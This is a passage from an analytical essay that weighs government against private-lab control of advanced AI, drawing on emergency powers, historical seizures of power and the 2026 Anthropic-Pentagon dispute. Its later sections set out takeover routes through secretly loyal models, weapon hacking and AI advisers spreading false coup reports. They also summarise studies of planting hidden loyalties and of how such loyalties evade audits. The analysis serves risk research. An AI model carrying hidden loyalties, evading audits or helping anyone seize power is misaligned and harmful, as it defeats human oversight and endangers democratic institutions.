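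A year's delay would matter far more in a power grab. After Trump lost the 2020 election, one of his lawyers urged him to use IEEPA to seize voting machines. Goitein points out that the law permits seizures only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only of a foreign enemy's property. Trump considered the idea but did not act on it. If he had, a ruling a year later that the order was illegal would have come long after the inauguration.

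### Who could be prosecuted afterwards

Fear of prison might deter a president from abusing emergency powers, but the Supreme Court made prison much less likely in *Trump v. United States* (2024), a case that arose from charges that Trump had tried to overturn the 2020 election. The Court ruled 6–3 that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that the Constitution gives to him alone, such as the pardon power. For his other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the case would not intrude on the work of the presidency. He has no immunity for private acts. Courts may not consider his motives when deciding whether an act was official.

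Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling would protect a president who organized a military coup to stay in power. Roberts called this "fear mongering" based on extreme hypotheticals, but he did not explain why she was wrong about the coup. Lower courts would have to decide how far the immunity reaches. South Korea's constitution is clearer, because it allows prosecutors to charge even a sitting president with insurrection, as they did with Yoon.

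The American ruling protects only the president. Officials who carry out his illegal orders can still go to prison unless he pardons them. If AI systems carried out the orders instead, prosecutors might have nobody left to charge, since even the people who built or installed the systems may not have known about any particular order. The combination of an immune president and a workforce that nobody can punish seems to us a bigger change than either alone.

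### Germany in 1933 and Peru in 1992

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president issue emergency decrees and suspend certain basic rights when public order was in serious danger. Parliament could revoke the decrees, but the president could dissolve parliament. Rule by decree was routine before Hitler took office. In 1932 President Hindenburg issued about 60 emergency decrees, while parliament passed five laws.

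Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. Two days later he dissolved parliament and called new elections. The parliament building burned on 27 February. The next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and allowed the police to hold people without charge. The police arrested thousands of Communists. The Nazis still won only 44% of the vote on 5 March.

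On 23 March 1933, with Nazi paramilitaries in the chamber, Germany's parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The Act allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. All 81 Communists and 26 Social Democrats were absent, mostly because they were under arrest or in hiding. If all 107 had been there to vote against it, the Act would still have passed, with 69% of the votes when it needed two-thirds, because the Catholic Centre Party supported it after Hitler promised to respect the churches and the courts. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party.

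Alberto Fujimori made much less effort to follow the law. He won Peru's presidency in 1990, but his party held less than a fifth of the seats in the lower house. On the night of 5 April 1992, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, reorganizing the courts and suspending parts of the constitution. The constitution allowed a president to dissolve only the lower house, and only if that house had voted out three cabinets, which had not happened. Soldiers surrounded Congress and detained journalists and politicians. Military commanders backed Fujimori, and in polls about four in five Peruvians approved. Foreign governments pressed him to restore elections, so he held a vote for a new congress that November. That congress wrote a constitution that allowed him to run again, and he stayed in office until 2000.

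The appearance of legality clearly helped Hitler. The historian Karl Dietrich Bracher argued that it reassured civil servants and judges who might have resisted an open coup. But Fujimori succeeded without it because the public and the army supported him. President Pedro Castillo had support from neither when he tried to dissolve Peru's Congress in December 2022. The army and the police refused to back him, and Congress removed him within hours.

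An AI system trained to follow the law would have had clear grounds to refuse Fujimori's orders. In Germany, the same system could have objected to the arrests and threats that preceded the Enabling Act, but after the act passed it would have found the cabinet's decrees legally valid. Training AI to obey the law therefore gives a country little protection against a leader who can change the law first.

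### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

The best-known statistical study, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%, so the estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Both figures are relative increases. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%.

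Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019) measured democratic decline using ratings by thousands of country experts, who identified 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. According to the article, the analysis took account of other influences such as economic development and inequality. But most emergencies don't end in a power grab. *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) counts at least 137 countries that had a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

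The main difficulty is reverse causation. A democracy that is already failing may be more likely to declare an emergency, as Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge when they compare emergencies to a fever. A violent uprising could also cause both the emergency and the democratic decline.

Natural disasters partly test whether emergency powers themselves harm democracy, because a leader can't cause an earthquake. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) covers 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Most of its measures of democracy improved when governments declared an emergency over a natural disaster. The measures fell when the reason was armed conflict or mass protest, and did not change when it was terrorism. Peltz, in *The abuse of emergency provisions*, finds a similar difference between disasters and domestic political crises. But IGCC's *Climate Disasters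 Are Putting Democracies to the Test*, which covers nearly 100 democracies, reports that repeated disasters can lead to democratic backsliding, mainly through emergency measures that are hard to reverse.

The evidence fits the view that emergency powers are most dangerous during political conflict, when a leader has opponents to use them against. It fits less well with the view that declaring an emergency turns a well-meaning government into a dictatorship, which these studies don't establish. The first view is enough for the stacking argument, which concerns what a leader could do if he wanted to seize power.

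### What AGI would add

AGI would probably help a president less with finding unused emergency powers than with details, such as working out which of the 137 provisions could hurt a particular newspaper or charity. At the ten-cent price in the surveillance example, a model could search the tens of millions of words in the US Code for a few dollars. But the Brennan Center has already published a list of emergency powers, and Trump's lawyers found a new use for IEEPA without AGI. The most inventive readings may also fail in court. Roberts thought it was "telling" that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in half a century.

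AGI could draft orders faster than courts could review them. On average, the number of unlawful orders in force equals the number issued each month multiplied by the months it takes to strike one down. A president who issues two a month and loses each case after six months has 12 in force at any time. If he issued 20 a month, he would have 120, and more if the extra cases slowed the courts down. Courts can act faster. In 1952 the Supreme Court took less than eight weeks to rule that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and he gave them back.

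Drafting speed may not limit a president, since Trump signed more than 200 executive orders in 2025. A president's opponents could also use AI to write lawsuits, and a judge can suspend an order within days. But in June 2025 the Supreme Court restricted judges' power to block a policy for people who have not sued, so a president could gain from issuing many orders that each affect different people.

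AGI would most change how emergency orders are carried out. Forethought's coup report notes that governments often leave legal powers partly unused because they lack staff. Turkey shows how much labour an emergency can take up. After the failed coup of 2016, President Erdoğan declared an emergency, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut down 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority. Officials had to compile the lists, and the state lost the work of teachers, judges and civil servants. With AGI, a president could get much of the paperwork done without new staff and have software do many of the vacant jobs. He could then dismiss far more people without disrupting the government's work.

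Some decrees already need few officials. When the US Treasury orders a freeze on someone's assets, banks carry out most of it because they risk heavy fines if they don't. AGI adds less to such powers than to dismissals or mass detention.

### The executive coup scenario

Forethought's report describes an imaginary "executive coup" in which a head of state takes power mostly through political and legal means, without an automated army. The table divides it into steps and gives our reading of whether a US president could lawfully take each one today.

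| Step in the scenario | Could a US president do it lawfully? |
|---|---|
| Put all frontier AI development under a new agency, citing national security | Partly. He can use contracts and export controls, but he would need Congress to create and fund the agency or take over the labs. |
| Get exclusive personal access to a huge AI workforce | Probably, if the government owned the systems, because he controls access to classified material. |
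| Win landslide elections with AI-designed messages | Partly. He can campaign with AI, but he can't spend public money on the campaign. |
| Watch the population | Partly. Agencies can buy data, but they generally need a warrant to read Americans' messages. |
| Bring cases selectively against opponents | Not if he targets them for their politics, though defendants can rarely prove it. |
| Secretly attack critical infrastructure and blame a foreign power | No. |
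| Invoke emergency powers in response | Yes on its face, as long as nobody discovers who carried out the attack. |
| Dissolve the legislature and replace it | No. |

Only the cyberattack and the dissolution of the legislature are plainly illegal. The cyberattack is secret, and AI could carry it out without human accomplices. The president dissolves the legislature only at the end, when he has overwhelming public support and few effective checks remain. Until then, most officials would see only steps that were lawful or at least arguably lawful. This fits the view in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (Huq and Ginsburg, 2018) that the US Constitution protects poorly against gradual democratic erosion.

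The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and the elections are probably its weakest part. It depends on AI persuading voters well enough to produce landslides while the other side has nothing comparable. Americans elect only about a third of the Senate every two years, so winning full control could take several years. During that time the president would have to keep the best AI to himself and hide his role in the attack. Investigators sometimes uncover such plans, as they did with the drone flights Yoon approved to create a pretext for martial law.

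### Does a company have anything similar?

Inside their own company, a lab's executives can act faster than a president. They can cite a security emergency and restrict the best model to five people that afternoon, without having to publish an order or renew it each year. A company's decisions can also affect outsiders, as when Twitter and Facebook suspended a sitting president's accounts in January 2021.

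An AI company's decisions bind only its employees and customers. It can't freeze a stranger's bank account or close a road, and a soldier who detained someone on its instructions would have no legal defence. Its executives could try to persuade a president to declare an emergency that suited them, but the president would still have to sign the decree. So the claim that companies have no counterpart to emergency powers seems right, except that a company may be able to create exclusive access to AGI more easily than a government can.

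### How emergencies end

Defenders of government control can reply that courts and legislatures have often ended emergencies. The Supreme Court stopped Truman, and South Korea's Assembly voted down martial law within hours. The US Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that Biden signed. Voters can end emergencies too. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, jailed opponents and censored the press under an emergency she declared in 1975, but lost the election she called in 1977.

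Other emergencies have lasted much longer. Dozens declared under IEEPA are still in force, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, as Roberts noted in the tariff case. Most of these are routine foreign sanctions and don't threaten democracy. Turkey is more worrying because parliament wrote many of the emergency powers into ordinary law when the emergency ended in 2018. A legislature is a weak check when the leader's own party controls it. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date, according to V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding*. Parliament ended that arrangement in June but gave the government new emergency powers at the same time.

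Voting rules also affect how easily a legislature can end an emergency. South Korea's Assembly needed only a majority to end martial law, and the president had no veto. To end an emergency against a president's wishes, the US Congress needs 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes. Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* describes bipartisan support for reform. Under the leading proposals, an emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it, so a president would need a majority to continue it. Thirty days could still be too long if AI carried out decrees as soon as the president signed them. In Germany, only 23 days passed between the decree that suspended basic rights and the Enabling Act.

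## Courts, officers and law as checks on a government that holds AGI

A supporter of government control can accept that AGI would strengthen every power a president has, but argue that the courts, officers and laws that restrained past presidents would also restrain one with AGI. American presidents have commanded an army since 1789, and none has used it to make himself a dictator. On this view, a lab's chief executive would face no comparable checks.

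### Old institutions and new ones

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of developing AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the country will need it to, whoever is president. He expects the leading labs to join a national project more or less voluntarily, in a relationship similar to Boeing's with the Pentagon, and Congress to help fund it. The army would not have to employ the researchers. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

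Much of his case concerns foreign spies and the safety of the technology. His argument about power grabs starts from the claim that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful military weapon. Democracies put elected governments in charge of their weapons, and he sees no reason to make an exception. If the labs stay private, he thinks a chief executive could plausibly overthrow the government. He says the military could already do that "if it wanted to", but courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders restrain it. He also points out that nobody tries to check the government's nuclear weapons by giving companies their own.

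Labs have a much worse record, in his view, because their special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. One failure is weak evidence about labs in general, but it is the best-known test of a board's power over a lab's chief executive.

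Others want public control because they distrust the labs' owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a country can't leave to oligarchs. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he says he wants the government to seize the companies without rescuing their investors. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that both labs' founders promised to develop AI in humanity's interest, then gave in to market pressure like everyone else. They think a public owner could align the models with democratic values instead of profits.

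Ackerman also objects that the AI industry is "embedding itself within the Security State". Nationalization would not obviously solve that problem, because the security agencies answer to the president, and so would a nationalized lab unless Congress put someone else in charge. His argument is a reason to take AGI away from billionaires, but it leaves open which public body should have it.

### A state too weak to restrain anyone

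Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that the state could also become too weak, a danger the stacking argument leaves out. They borrow the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. A free society needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a public strong enough to restrain the state. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while one that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" and leaves people unprotected from whoever holds private power.

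AGI could give officials far better surveillance and control, or it could spread so quickly among companies and other groups that the state can no longer govern them. A tax office that still works on paper, for example, could not audit a company whose accounts a million AI workers had arranged. Governments are often slow to use new technology even when it works. Bullock and colleagues cite a trial in which software identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed the results, but the tax department had no clear process for acting on them.

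If the absent Leviathan is the bigger danger, keeping AGI away from the government could be a mistake, because a lab that no police force or regulator can control can escape the law without capturing a state. But the paper only partly supports government control, since it takes the danger of a despotic state just as seriously. One of the three channels of change it describes is automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, and that discretion gives a reluctant official the chance to refuse. Its remedies include privacy-protecting technology and agencies in which people keep meaningful oversight of the machines.

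### Does the record carry over?

Aschenbrenner's critics reply that past restraint depended on human participation, which AGI could replace. For example, the US military could seize power, but most of its members don't want to. People have always carried out the laws, so the historical record can't show how well the laws would work without them.

Aschenbrenner accepts this reasoning for labs. In a footnote, he says that a chief executive's coup would not need the lab's employees to cooperate, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same reasoning applies to a president's staff. Forethought's coup report treats the two cases alike and warns that executives or officials could demand exclusive access to the best systems, citing security or productivity.

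Courts also depend on people to carry out their orders. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. In July 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations. He complied, and resigned 16 days after the ruling. He had little choice, because his support in Congress had collapsed and he could not count on officials to help him defy the Court. A president staffed by AI systems that obeyed him would have had less to fear from the ruling.

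The American record of no president seizing power is also too short to rule out a risk that most people would find alarming, even if AGI changed nothing. If a president had a 1% chance of successfully seizing power in any given year, the chance of it not happening in the 237 years since 1789 would be about 9%. Over 20 years, the same annual risk adds up to about 18%. Labs have a much shorter record, which shouldn't give anyone much comfort either.

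*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports a national project but agrees with critics that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". It proposes controls similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person could use superintelligence unchecked. But a US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, so the nuclear system also depends on officers refusing to carry out illegal orders. General John Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said in 2017 that he would refuse such an order.

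Aschenbrenner would be right if a government with AGI still needed officers and officials whom the president could not easily replace, or if its AI systems obeyed the courts when the president disagreed with them. His case would also be stronger if one lab were about to gain such a large lead that the police and courts could no longer control it. The critics would be right if the government replaced those officers and officials with AI systems that obeyed the president, and the labs remained ordinary companies that a prosecutor could investigate.

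Both sides could be right at different times. In the first years of AGI, a president would still depend on human soldiers, so the old checks would keep much of their strength. They would weaken as machines took over more of the work, and a government project created in the early years would probably still exist when that happened. Aschenbrenner's argument seems to us weakest in relying on checks that the project itself could gradually make obsolete.

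### Two uses that Anthropic refused

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who decides what a military AI may do. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms let the military use the models for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

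The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using a model or switch the model off, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which concerned surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI.

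The demand for "all lawful uses" is broader than it sounds. For example, the government maintains that it can lawfully buy Americans' location data without a warrant, so the phrase could cover some of what Anthropic was trying to prevent.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei said on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" accept.

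### The blacklist

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. If the company was unhelpful during that time, he wrote, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency", with "major civil and criminal consequences". Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

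Federal agencies complied quickly. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and more than ten other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, took steps against it over the following days. The judge in California later ruled that most of the agencies in the lawsuit had acted unlawfully. Their compliance is weak evidence of how they would respond to a coup, because a president can normally tell agencies which software to use and few officials would risk their jobs over a chatbot. But it does show that an unlawful order can take effect quickly when it looks like routine administration.

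Hegseth signed the formal finding that Anthropic was a supply chain risk afterwards, on 3 March. He based it mainly on a four-page memo from Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, which described the company as hostile. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and told him that "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Challenges under one of them, a 2018 law, must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

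| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who could pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2–1 |
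| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures 27 days after Trump's post. She rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (2026). The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency order to suspend her ruling, which limited the immediate damage to Anthropic.

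In August Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if the company had kept quiet, and she found that it had not shown this. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for years while giving Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praising its work. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael complained in his memo about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

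By then the government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hidden. Judge Lin ruled that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing before punishing it, and that the law Hegseth used did not allow him to order a general boycott by contractors. She rejected a claim that Trump had breached the separation of powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reports that the government said it would appeal.

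The Pentagon had more success in September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it had "ample support" for excluding Claude from its supply chain. He pointed out that the restrictions Anthropic builds into its models had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing operation overseas, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. He saw no violation of free speech, because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and not on its support for regulating AI.

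The courts described some of the same events very differently. According to Judge Lin, the dispute over the operation began when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a conversation with another contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that he had no objection. She also found that one set of refusals occurred because the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The laws also differ in their wording, and a company can more easily count as "any person" who might interfere with a system than as "an adversary".

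The D.C. Circuit's ruling covers only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, so it did not restore the wider boycott. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the law's definition of a risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. By late November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

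### Nineteen days in June

While both cases were pending, the government used a different power, export controls, against the same company and kept Mythos and Fable off the market from 12 June to 1 July. The supply chain dispute had concerned sales to the government and its contractors, while the export order took the models away from everyone else as well.

Relations had partly recovered by the time of the order, so it was not necessarily a second punishment. In April Amodei had held talks with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

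But the June order shows how much a company's chances in court depend on which legal power the government uses. Anthropic won several of its claims in California under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The main export control law, passed in 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from that kind of review. A company could still argue that such an order violated the Constitution, but it would have a harder case. The June order also ended eight weeks before Judge Lin issued her main ruling on the February measures.

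### Who should decide what an army may do?

The government has a serious argument. If a supplier such as Anthropic can forbid some lawful uses of its product, its chief executive is making part of the country's defence policy, and voters can't remove a chief executive as they can a president. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the point more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business. But he objects when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product, because commanders then can't be sure what they have bought.

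A company that can decide which wars its software is used in has some power over the state, as Ukraine discovered when Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink to Crimea. An executive with worse motives could use the same kind of control for his own benefit, so it matters to the risk of a power grab from inside a lab.

However, the argument supports finding another supplier much more strongly than it supports a blacklist. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to a competitor, and he acknowledged that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticizes the ruling for widening what counts as a supply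 chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

### From punishing a supplier to seizing power

The dispute supports the stacking argument's claim that a government can pressure a lab in ways the lab can't match. Within a week, the administration threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation, banned it from federal agencies and told its customers to leave. Anthropic could only refuse, speak publicly and sue. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

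The case also gives Aschenbrenner some support. A judge ruled against the president and the defense secretary within a month, during a military conflict, and her order largely worked. Anthropic is still in business, and its chief executive has not been arrested.

Nobody was trying to seize the state, though, so the case can't show how courts would perform if someone tried. Anthropic had money, good lawyers and months to wait for a final ruling. The administration had little to gain from defying the court, since it could buy AI elsewhere. A president who expected to lose office or go to prison if he obeyed a ruling would have much more to gain from defying it. Judge Lin also relied on angry posts and careless emails as evidence of motive, and a government that wanted to hide its motives could use AI to write messages that didn't reveal them.

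Competition between labs makes it harder for any one person to have exclusive access to AGI, but it also makes a single lab's refusal easy to get around. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic with OpenAI the day it cut ties. Stopping a president from getting an AI workforce that obeys only him would require either every capable lab to refuse or the law to forbid it.

The September ruling could matter more for a future power grab than the February posts. The D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier partly because its model might refuse a task. That is a reasonable concern for an army at war, but a model that refuses illegal orders would raise the same concern. If the ruling stands, a president who wanted obedient AI might not have to order anyone to build it, because his officials could keep rejecting models that might refuse, and each rejection could be lawful.

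## What a power grab from inside a lab would need

The fourth premise of the stacking argument is that a lab head, who has AI but no army, is in a harder position than a president, who has an army but needs AI. Aschenbrenner still thinks a lab's chief executive could plausibly overthrow the government, and Forethought's coup report describes several ways one might try.

### What a lab's leaders start with

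A lab can use its best models for months before anyone else. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that this gives a chief executive exclusive access by default, while a head of state would have to intervene heavily in a lab's work to get it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to organizations it had picked, so that they could fix their software first. The precaution was sensible, but it also meant a company decided who could use a capability that matters to states.

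A lab also controls training, so its staff know what went into a model, while a government that buys the model gets only the finished product. If one lab is far ahead of the others, outsiders may lack the expertise to judge its models. American officials now test the leading labs' models before release, which reduces the lab's advantage, but they would have to find something that the model's builders had tried to hide.

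### How a lab could get armed force

In one route Forethought describes, a chief executive replaces his researchers with AI systems that openly obey him, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation builds the same loyalty into its successor. Eventually the armed forces buy weapons that these systems designed or control. The military may inspect the weapons carefully, but by then the loyalty could be several generations old, and the systems could have worked hard to pass the inspection.

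Another route is to hack weapons the military already has. A lab with much better hacking AI than anyone else might disable some autonomous systems and take over others. This only becomes possible once armies use such weapons widely, and it is easier if most of the weapons share the same software.

A lab could instead build its own armed force. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates all its own jobs, makes years' worth of inventions in months, and raises trillions of dollars for factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make an army of small drones. Everything the company does before that order could be ordinary business. This route needs the biggest technical lead, because the company must outbuild a state before the state reacts.

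A lab might also be able to seize power without weapons of its own. If most officers relied on one AI system for advice, whoever secretly controlled it could use every copy to tell them at the same moment that a coup had already succeeded. The coup plotters Singh studied seized radio stations for the same purpose. Armies will probably use AI advisers long before they use robot infantry, so this danger could come earlier than the others. The lab's chief executive would still need some officers willing to start the coup.

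Davidson sees serious obstacles to this. A lab can't be sure what tests someone will invent later, and a stored copy of a model could expose its makers five years after they trained it. A modern military would also use hundreds of specialized systems rather than one general model, and the lab would have to keep hidden control of them while contractors and security officers checked the designs. A president who openly demands loyal AI doesn't run this risk of exposure. Davidson gives this as a reason the presidential route might be more likely, although he sees considerations on both sides.

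### Can outsiders find a secret loyalty?

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026) distinguishes loyalties by how often they operate and how freely the model chooses what to do. They range from a model that takes one fixed action when it sees a particular phrase to one that looks in every conversation for ways to help its hidden master. In July 2025 xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to be checking Elon Musk's stated views before it answered some political questions. The company said this was unintended.

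Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, deliberately gave models a secret loyalty to test whether auditors could find it. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a freely downloadable model, to encourage extremist users to commit harmful acts that would benefit a particular politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and almost never when the user was not an extremist or the politician was someone else.

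The researchers then tried five ways of getting the models to reveal the loyalty, collecting 30 answers from each model with each method. Auditors who did not know the politician's name got no revealing answers, even when they knew what kind of user would trigger the behaviour. Once they knew the name, the best method exposed the loyalty in five of 30 answers (17%), which a careful auditor would notice. Someone checking military AI for loyalty to a coup plotter would have a short list of suspects, starting with the head of the lab that made it. But when the researchers mixed the harmful training examples with much more ordinary text, even auditors who knew the name got at most one revealing answer in 30.

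Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 conversations from each set of training data and rated how worrying each one was. When 1/8 of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations rated most worrying came from the harmful part. When only 1/32 was harmful, one of the three rated most worrying did. Such checks would help catch a foreign spy or a rogue employee, but would help much less against a chief executive who controls access to the data. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* also warns that innocent-looking data can pass on hidden traits.

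Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tested a wider range of hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* (2026). They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. One of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which tried many prompts. Tools that examined the model's inner workings did worse than the prompting tool. On the hardest group of models, the investigator succeeded 22% of the time on average.

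The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one would probably do better. But a lab could also use stronger AI to hide a loyalty. People with more access have had more success. In an earlier contest described by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports better detection on some of the AuditBench models when auditors compare a model with a reference version. A lab hiding a loyalty could refuse to hand over that version.

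Labs also miss problems they want to find. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic admitted in September 2026 that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". That problem arose by accident, and a loyalty that skilled people had deliberately hidden would presumably be harder to find.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, wrote that models did not yet have the awareness and independence to scheme for a hidden master across many situations, though they might soon. They considered simpler hidden triggers already feasible and all the main defences underdeveloped. A simple trigger might be enough for a coup if it made weapons change sides on a single command. On this evidence, a government should not rely on inspecting finished models. It has a better chance of finding hidden loyalties or triggers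 if it can also see how the lab trained the models, or if someone who saw the training reports them.

### Fewer people to notice

A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model today would need help from engineers, any of whom could report him. That protection is shrinking as AI agents do more of the engineers' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. Agents led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them.

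People still choose the general direction of research and approve major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But labs expect that in 2027 or 2028 AI will be able to develop its successors without human involvement. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly that AI agents could escape human control. The same lack of oversight would help an executive who gave the agents their orders and decided what the monitors looked for, because he would no longer need to persuade a team of engineers to keep a secret.

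The executive might still hesitate because he distrusts his own AI. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, suggests that an executive who can build a model with hidden loyalties should worry that it has hidden goals of its own. Davidson isn't convinced, because the lab could keep some of its tests secret from the model. But he agrees that a company worried about losing control of its AI would be slower to put it into an army.

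### Raids, power cuts and arrests

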